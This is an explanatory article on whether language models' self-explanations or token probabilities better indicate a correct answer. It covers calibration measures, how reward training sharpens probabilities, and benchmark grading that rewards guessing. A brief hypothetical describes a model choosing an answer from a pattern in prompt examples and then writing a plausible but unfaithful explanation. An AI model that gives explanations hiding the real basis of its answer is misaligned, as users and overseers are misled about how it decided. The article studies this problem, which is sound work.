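# Language-model explanations and token probabilities as signs of a correct answer

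## The two signals and how each is judged

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model only to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, are instruction tuning (training on example requests and good responses), preference optimization (training towards the responses that raters prefer) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards, for instance for a correct solution to a maths problem).

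Two possible signs that a model's answer is correct are the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens and the explanation it writes for the answer. According to one view, explanations get better as answers get better, while token probabilities become less reliable as developers scale models up and train them further. If that is correct, a user should judge an answer by its explanation rather than its token probabilities. The two claims rest on largely separate research, though, and researchers use "confidence", "calibrated" and "good explanation" in more than one sense.

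### Where each signal comes from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions, each followed by lettered options and the word "Answer:". In one example, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The model then predicts the next token. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.90 to B, 0.06 to A and 0.01 to C, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over the rest of its vocabulary. The 0.90 is the token probability of the answer B. (Some researchers rescale the probabilities so that the options alone add up to one, which here gives 0.93 for B.) The model has to compute this number to produce an answer, so nobody needs to ask for it.

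The letters do useful work here, since each option is a single token and one number covers the whole answer. Longer answers need a rule for combining numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard one, which multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

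The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of only 0.59. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean (the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens), which is 0.9 in this example.

The token probability of an answer is the chance that its tokens come next after a particular prompt. Researchers have to check whether it also matches the chance that the answer is correct. Changing the prompt can change the token probability even when the answer and its correctness stay the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) bases its whole experimental design on this point.

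If the prompt also asks for reasons, the model might write that Washington took office in 1789, before any other president. This is a self-explanation, text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. The model picks each word of it from a probability distribution, just as it picked B, and this procedure doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the computation that gave B a probability of 0.90.

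The reasons can come before or after the answer, and the order matters. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. When the reasons come first, they form a chain of thought, and the model chooses its letter based on them. The token probability is then P(B | question, reasoning). If the reasoning ends with "so it was Washington", this is probably close to 1, whatever probability the model would have given B before reasoning.

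A post-hoc explanation is one the model gives after its answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The request for an explanation still can, because it is part of the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, raises the worry that asking for reasons alters the decision they are supposed to explain.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns against assuming that a chain of thought shows how the model got to its answer, or that a post-hoc explanation does not. Reasoning can precede an answer without having caused it, if the model would have given the same answer anyway. An explanation given afterwards can be accurate, just as a person can correctly report why she took the bus this morning.

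### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Besides assigning probabilities, a model can write out how sure it is, for example "95% sure", which is called verbalized confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible sources for it. It may be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it may come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the readout account were true, verbalized confidence would add little to the token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues use a measure between the two signals. They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of the token "True". This probability reflects the model's judgment of the answer rather than how likely the model was to generate it.

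Semantic confidence is the probability a model gives to an answer's meaning, counting all the ways of wording it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the capital of France, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these three have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Rome" has 0.1. The meaning "Paris" then has a probability of 0.9, even though the most likely single string has only 0.4. In practice, researchers estimate semantic confidence by sampling many responses, using another model to reduce each one to a short answer, and taking the share of the most common answer.

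For a lettered question answered without reasoning, semantic confidence and the top token probability are nearly equal, but they differ once the model reasons first. If seven of ten sampled chains of thought end in B and three in A, each with a probability of 0.99 on its final letter, the token probability is 0.99 in every response but the semantic confidence is 0.7. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, criticize researchers for often treating different confidence measures as interchangeable. A claim that a model is well calibrated means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

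### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated when it agrees with how often the answers are right: of all the answers with a confidence of 70%, 70% are correct. This is a property of a collection of answers, since a single answer is simply right or wrong. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

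ECE = Σ (group size / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Kim and Kang group predictions into ten intervals of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. The two methods can give somewhat different figures for the same data.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

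A made-up set of 100 answers shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The upper group is overconfident by 0.09 and the lower group by 0.55, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.274, which is bad. The AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, making 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them. Another 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 are ties, which count as half a pair each and add 354. The AUROC is therefore 1,650 / 2,100 = 0.786, which is decent.

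Replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.40 makes confidence match accuracy in both groups, so the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.786 because it depends only on the order of the answers, which has not changed. A signal can therefore lose its calibration and still separate right answers from wrong ones, a combination that researchers do find in chat models. However, someone had to check 100 answers to learn that those given 0.95 were right only 40% of the time. A user without that record would see 0.99 and 0.95, which both look nearly certain.

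The opposite failure is also possible. If all 100 answers get a confidence of 0.70, the overall share of right answers, the ECE is again zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Ghosh and colleagues compare such a signal to a weather forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

The Brier score reflects both failures. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The original labels score 0.276, the constant 0.70 scores 0.21 and the relabelled version scores 0.15. The score equals reliability (squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average) plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. Relabelling reduces the reliability term from 0.126 to zero and leaves the resolution at 0.06. For the constant forecast, both reliability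 and resolution are zero.

### What makes an explanation good

Explanations have no single scale of this kind, and "good" can refer to at least four properties. Ye and Durrett define two of them. An explanation is factual if its statements are true or, when the question comes with a passage, if the passage supports them. It is consistent if the answer follows from it. In their example of a consistent explanation that is false, a model was asked about the length of a manga series. It wrote that the series had 64 chapters and answered 64, although the passage gave the figure as 24. In their example of inconsistency, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man.

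If an explanation has both properties in the strict sense, meaning that its statements are true and entail the answer, the answer must be right. The link between good explanations and right answers is therefore partly logical. Three questions remain open: how often models write such explanations, how often a right answer comes with a bad explanation, and whether a reader who doesn't already know the answer can tell good explanations from bad ones.

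*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong or when the explanation has nothing to do with how the model chose the answer.

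An explanation can meet the other criteria without being faithful. Suppose the prompt for the question about the first president opened with several solved examples in which the correct option was always (B). The model picks (B) because of that pattern, then writes that Washington took office in 1789. This explanation is factual, consistent and plausible, but unfaithful. If the model had written "I chose (B) because the earlier answers were all (B)", the explanation would have been faithful but a very poor reason to believe the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who likewise distinguishes a correct argument for the answer from a correct description of the model's decision.

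Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to measure. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, note that there are no ground-truth explanations to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg add that asking people to rate explanations does not help. People cannot see the model's reasoning, or they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If Washington were moved to option (C) in the example, an observer who had read the explanation about 1789 would expect the model to choose (C), while one who had read the explanation about the pattern would expect it to stay with (B). Other tests rest on other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language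 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, cautions that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### What the evidence has to answer

The view that explanations improve while probabilities deteriorate raises three questions: whether good explanations accompany right answers, whether token probabilities lose calibration with scale and further training, and which signal better reflects the reasoning behind an answer.

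To judge a model's answer by its explanation, a user needs explanation quality to correlate with correctness across that model's answers. The finding that better models explain better doesn't establish this, because it is a correlation across models. For example, model A might get 50 of 100 questions right and write 50 good explanations, while model B gets 90 right and writes 90 good ones. Quality and accuracy rise together, but these totals don't show which explanations go with which answers. If the two are unrelated within each model, 81 of B's 90 good explanations accompany right answers, and so do 9 of its 10 poor ones. B's answer is then right 90% of the time whether the explanation is good or poor, so reading the explanation doesn't help the user judge the answer.

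Pooling both models' answers hides the problem. In A, 25 of the 50 answers with good explanations are right, as are 25 of the 50 with poor ones. Yet across all 200 answers, 106 of the 140 with good explanations (76%) are right, compared with 34 of the 60 with poor ones (57%). This difference arises entirely because the better model gives more of the good explanations.

A correlation between groups can differ from the correlation between individuals, even in sign. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Among individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.526. The usual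 explanation is that immigrants had settled in states where literacy was high. Machine translation offers an example closer to language models. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), the automatic score BLEU can correlate above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems and below 0.5 with ratings of single sentences. Studies that grade many explanations from one model, for both right and wrong answers, are therefore more useful for judging whether an explanation is a sign of a correct answer than any comparison of old models with new ones.

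The question about calibration, by contrast, is about differences between models, or between versions of one model before and after some stage of training. It matters which measure a study reports, because ECE can rise even when the signal ranks answers as well as before.

Whether a signal reflects a system's reasoning is a separate question from whether it predicts correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system decided.

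Token probabilities need a different test because a probability doesn't include the factors behind an answer, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful in the way an explanation can. The probability comes directly from the computation that selects the answer. A researcher can remove the run of (B) answers from the prompt, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the probability of B falls.

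## Theory: why pretraining calibrates probabilities and later training can undo it

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token in real text. At each token, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Calibration is not an explicit goal of this process, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain how it can arise as a by-product. Their explanation also shows what is lost when developers switch to training on rewards.

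### The easy gain in a miscalibrated model

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Leaving aside how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers, its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. If it lowered every 0.7 to 0.6 and shared the difference among the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, the penalty would fall to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. The model could make this change without learning anything new about the questions. Training reduces the average penalty through billions of small adjustments, so it should already have made such a simple correction.

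The formal definition of confidence calibration looks only at the top answer. Let c be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question, let k* be the answer with the highest probability, and let y_k* be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is confidence-calibrated if

E[ y_k* − c_k* | c_k* ] = 0

This means that top answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the answers at once, is a much stronger property. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect ordinary training to produce it.

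They prove that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no rule can lower its loss by raising or lowering the top answer's probability according to its current value. They also prove a version for imperfect models, which implies that the best such rule lowers the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. An error of 0.1 therefore allows a reduction of at least 0.02 (0.023 in the example), whereas an error of 0.01 may allow only 0.0002. Pretraining thus puts strong pressure on a model to reduce large calibration errors, but only weak pressure to reduce small ones.

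Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a shorter argument for a weaker property. They take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare how often such strings occur in the model's output and in the training text. The difference, δ, is the slope of the loss when one scales the probabilities of all those strings up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. The property is weaker because δ measures calibration at only one threshold, while ECE measures it across the whole range.

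A calibrated model can still write falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated base model must write some. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday it has not learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so the token probability correctly indicates that whatever date it writes is almost certainly false.

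### From tokens to meanings

The argument is simplest when the answer is a single token, such as a letter. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues apply the same definition to semantic confidence, so every way of saying that Paris is the capital of France counts as one answer.

The same gain is now harder to achieve. To lower the probability of all Paris-type answers from 0.7 to 0.6, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before any answer appears. The first token might be "Paris", "It's" or "The", and a response that begins with "The" might end in Paris or in Rome. The right adjustment depends on how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. So the model must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts writing, though it doesn't have to identify the right answer.

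Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a base model that can predict its own answers in this way will be semantically calibrated. They have proved only part of the argument. They prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of easy gains, for meanings as well as for single tokens. They also prove that a small circuit added to the model could compute the corrected token probabilities, given running estimates of where the response is heading. This shows that a model could represent the correction, but not that training would find it. Finally, they assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. An earlier theorem supports this assumption for idealized training, which finds the best network of a given size.

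The theory also strictly applies only to the kind of text the model was trained on. "Calibrated" here means that the probabilities match the answers in such text, and those answers can be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

### Tests of the theory

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Training with objectives other than cross-entropy can break this calibration, and so can letting a model reason first, because on a hard maths problem the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Measurements could contradict only the first prediction, because in the other two cases the theory allows calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

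Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used four datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level maths problems, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. Each prompt included five solved examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. They estimated semantic confidence from 50 sampled responses per question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

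Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. It made little difference whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the pattern, with calibration errors as follows:

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning first | Post-trained, reasoning first |
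|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

When the base models reasoned before answering, their calibration errors rose to 0.20 or more, and the models were unexpectedly underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers is almost always right, but many of the individual chains of thought go wrong. If the most common answer gets 30 of the 50 votes on each of a thousand questions and is right on nearly all of them, the confidence, measured as the vote share, is 0.6, but the accuracy is close to 1. The vote share can be this low even if each chain ends in a confident answer.

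Post-training does not always worsen calibration, as the last column shows. When both versions reason first, the post-trained Qwen3 models have smaller calibration errors than the base models. But when the post-trained models answer in a sentence, their errors are 0.49 to 0.51, and with one-word answers they reach about 0.95. An error that large would require near-total confidence in answers that are nearly all wrong. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded overlong responses, so the 0.95 figure may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers.

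A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B better isolates the effect of the training objective. The first is the base model, the second was instruction-tuned with cross-entropy loss, and the third had the same instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective causes the miscalibration, rather than the switch to a chat format, although the comparison covers only one model family at one size. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is a broader claim than this comparison supports.

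Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism. The researchers added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first. They then compared how well the component predicted these distributions with the original model's calibration error on GSM8K. Models were well calibrated when their answers were easy to predict. The badly calibrated cases were the ones with reasoning, plus the smallest model when it answered in sentences. That last case is useful evidence because the model answered without reasoning, and its poor calibration still coincided with difficulty in predicting its own answers. The comparison is still a correlation across 15 data points from one model family.

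For base models that answered directly, calibration error had no visible relationship with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale. The theory has no term for model size either. If token probabilities do get worse as models develop, the cause under this account is later training, not scale.

### Why rewards favour overconfidence

Imagine a type of question where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Let q be the probability with which it writes A. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

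0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Sampling answers in proportion to the calibrated belief, with q = 0.7, gives an expected reward of 0.58, while always writing A gives 0.70. Each increase in q raises the reward, so training pushes q towards 1, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.7. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, by Yu, Niu and colleagues, attributes the problem to a right-or-wrong reward that ignores confidence and so does not penalize confident errors. That describes verbalized confidence well, since writing "95% sure" does not change the score. The problem is worse for token probabilities, because the reward rises as the model concentrates probability on its most likely answer.

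Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) under the new model, where π and π_ref are the new and reference probabilities. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

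π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. To verify this, one can rewrite the objective as β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Reward training thus multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. In the example, the average rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.315, the odds of A against B rise from 2.33 to about 8.3, so the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.89 and 0.11. Raising the original probabilities to the power 2.5 gives 0.410 and 0.049, and dividing each by their sum gives the same 0.89 and 0.11. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one, so a temperature of 2.5 restores 0.7 and 0.3 exactly.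 Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature to correct most of a post-trained model's miscalibration.

The next table applies the same β to other two-answer questions, assuming that the reference model is perfectly calibrated.

| Top answer's probability before reward training | After reward training | After temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.991 | 0.87 |
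| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

A single temperature nearly restores calibration in all four rows. The rows also stay in the same order, so the probabilities keep their discrimination despite losing calibration. Both results depend on a reward that tracks correctness and acts equally strongly on all questions.

If training had sharpened the probabilities on only some kinds of question, a temperature of 2.5 would correct those but lower a still-calibrated 0.70 elsewhere to 0.58. Changing the temperature also cannot help if the reward favours the wrong answer. Suppose raters like the reassuring tone of answer B, and its reward exceeds A's by 0.4. With the same β, A falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and B rises to 0.60. Raising the temperature moves both towards 0.50, but no temperature makes A more probable than B. And if β is so small that 0.7 and 0.9 both become indistinguishable from 1, no temperature can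 recover the difference between them.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured how much miscalibration remains after fitting a single temperature. They picked four models that were badly calibrated after preference training and left out the official post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated, so their figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. On multiple-choice questions from the same sources as the fitting data, one temperature lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu from 0.195 to 0.113 and that of Mistral-7B from 0.201 to 0.080. The other two models ended at 0.060 and 0.067. On a different set of questions, the same procedure lowered the ECE of Olmo2-7B only from 0.133 to 0.116. The miscalibration in these models was evidently not one uniform sharpening of their probabilities.

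Further training with cross-entropy on the correct letters worked better on the original sources, with errors of 0.024 to 0.065 across the four models. This fits the theory, because it restores an objective that penalizes confident wrong answers. But when Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on the text of the questions, without any explicit term for calibration, accuracy rose to 90% and calibration was poor again. Cross-entropy only guarantees calibration when no easy change to the model would lower its loss on new questions, and a model that overfits a small training set can fail to meet this condition. Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has started to rise.

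The formula for π* does not explain why preference training, which mostly compares chat responses, should affect the probabilities a model gives to lettered exam answers. Xiao and colleagues point to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the trained model tends to put more than 70% of the pair's probability on the preferred one. They propose that the same tendency affects lettered options, so that the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The overconfidence they measured is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it separately from other effects of preference training.

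### Grading that gives no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models also reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a model that admitted uncertainty would score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guessed. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and WildBench gave partial credit.

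They suggest stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability c of being right then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if c is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has an expected score of −2, so the model scores better by writing "I don't know".

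The mathematics about test scores is sound, but how much the tests shape the models is less certain, because developers don't have to train directly on benchmark scores, even if they use them to choose between training methods. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, whose summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations persist "partly" because of these incentives.

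The argument is also about which response a model gives, and rewarding guesses need not distort token probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable answer, a model can answer every question and still give its answer a calibrated probability of 0.7. The uncertainty would then appear in the token probability but not in the written text. Token probabilities become distorted when training samples the responses and rewards the right ones, as in the calculation with q.

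### Whether response probabilities are beliefs

In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that a probability of 0.99 on an answer that is right 70% of the time is often not a defect, although the discussion above treats it as one. They distinguish between estimating a distribution and predicting a response. Someone who has to call the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should call heads every time. The probability that the caller says "heads" is then 1, though the caller still believes the chance of heads is 0.6.

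The same difference can arise between two prompts about the same words. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned how people write should divide its probability between "are", "is" and other continuations according to how often people use them. If the prompt asks which word is most likely to come next, the correct response is the most common word, and the model should give it a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that the overconfidence that researchers find in instruction-tuned models is what one should expect from a system that gives its best answer. They consider it "a category error" to call this a calibration failure.

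Base models pose a difficulty for the broader form of this argument. Wagner and Abend expect probabilities to concentrate whenever the prompt calls for a prediction, even in a model with only ordinary pretraining. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models question-and-answer prompts, and the models stayed calibrated. A likely reason is that the solved examples looked like an answer key rather than a list of guesses. The probability that an answer appears in the key is the probability that it is correct, so a model predicting the key's text can be calibrated about correctness too. Wagner and Abend allow for such a case: if the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully, the probability of the words equals the probability of the event. They doubt that real text is often so faithful. For instance, earlier research found that language models tend to describe bananas as green,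 presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Their argument is stronger for reward-trained models, whose objective favours the best guess. But these models' probabilities can still be useful to someone checking an answer. Even if a response probability was never meant as a belief, it can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as in the table of sharpened probabilities, and the person checking can use a record of past answers to turn it into a calibrated estimate.

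Wagner and Abend prefer that the model state the probability in its answer, unless developers train a separate estimator. The most accurate answer to "How likely is the coin to land heads?" is "60%", so answering well no longer conflicts with reporting uncertainty. They concede that the probabilities models write today are often poorly calibrated, and that listing them becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. They think further training could reduce these limits on current models' abilities, whereas fixing token probabilities would require a different objective or different data.

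## Token probabilities measured across model sizes and training stages

In the measurements so far, larger base models are usually calibrated somewhat better than small ones or about the same, and post-training usually makes calibration much worse. Anyone who compares a small base model with a large chat model can therefore easily mistake the effect of post-training for an effect of size.

### Larger base models

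Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. They found that larger models were more accurate and, in almost all cases, had lower calibration error. Including solved examples in the prompt reduced the error further. Across individual tasks, however, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation, so a model could do badly on a task and still be well calibrated on it.

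These results depend on the question format, in which the models saw lettered options before choosing one. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model gave that option too little probability. But large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA in the lettered format, even though the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on common misconceptions.

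*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares sizes more cleanly, because its eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models predicted a token in ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, or the letter of the right answer in MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. On ordinary text, all eight had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On the names, larger models were clearly better calibrated.

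At every model size, accuracy on MMLU was barely above the 25% that guessing would give, yet ECE fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models' probabilities had moved into a lower and narrower range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of what they cannot do, but a model that gave every letter a probability of 0.25 would also be perfectly calibrated on these questions. The lower ECE reflects a useful reduction in unjustified confidence, but it doesn't show that the larger models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

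Longer pretraining had a similar effect. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, ECE on ordinary text fell early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, ECE fell until the final checkpoint, where it rose, possibly because of overfitting. Zhu and colleagues also compared sizes within other model families. Calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but with exceptions in the original LLaMA models. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration depended little on size in base models that answered directly.

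A newer test covers a much wider range of models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, looked for the "easy gain" that the theory says a calibrated model should not have. They took 45 public base models, from 7 million to 72 billion parameters, and recorded the probability p that each gave to its top choice for the next token in 96 recent web texts. Then they fitted a correction,

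g(p) = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ converts the result back into a probability. With a = 1 and b = 0, nothing changes. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which is the sort of correction an overconfident model would need. The other tokens share the rest of the probability in their original proportions. The researchers fitted a and b on half the texts, measured the change in loss on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

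The correction reduced the loss by at most 0.044%, for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. It reduced the loss by 0.0011% for Qwen2.5-72B and slightly increased it for the largest Delphi model. More flexible corrections, which could adjust every token's probability, reduced the loss by less than 0.34% in all 45 models.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured ECE directly for the Pythia and Qwen models and found values from about 0.004 to 0.016. Within Qwen2.5, the 72-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.0076 lower than the 0.5-billion-parameter model's, and the uncertainty range for this difference excluded zero. The difference between 14 and 72 billion parameters was only 0.0007 and could have been chance, as could the drop of 0.0025 between the smallest and largest dense Qwen3 models they compared. So increasing model size reduces ECE slightly at first, after which there is little error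 left to remove.

This evidence has two limits. A failed correction doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, since a better correction might have found more error. The test also covers only the next token of web text, which these models learned to predict, so it can't establish that a probability of 0.8 on an exam answer means an 80% chance of being right, although Kadavath and colleagues found something close to that in their largest models.

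### Errors that build up in long texts

In the Ravanbakhsh test, people had written all the text before the token the model had to predict. When a model writes a long answer, each token depends on text the model itself has produced, which can cause errors that would not show up in a single prediction.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured these errors in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* by comparing two averages. The log loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of human text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. The entropy is the same average over text sampled from the model. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. For example, a model with a log loss of 2.0 per token on human stories but an entropy of 2.6 per token on its own spreads its probability too widely, and its text tends to become incoherent. If the entropy is too low, the text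 tends to become repetitive.

Base models received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families and had up to 72 billion parameters. Their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text got longer, while their entropy on text they generated kept rising, so the gap between the two widened.

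Cao and colleagues estimated how much size helps by fitting a power law, in which the calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and around −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have 11% less error in prose and 50% less in code. Newer families did somewhat better than these averages, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. In the older families, the exponent for prose was about zero.

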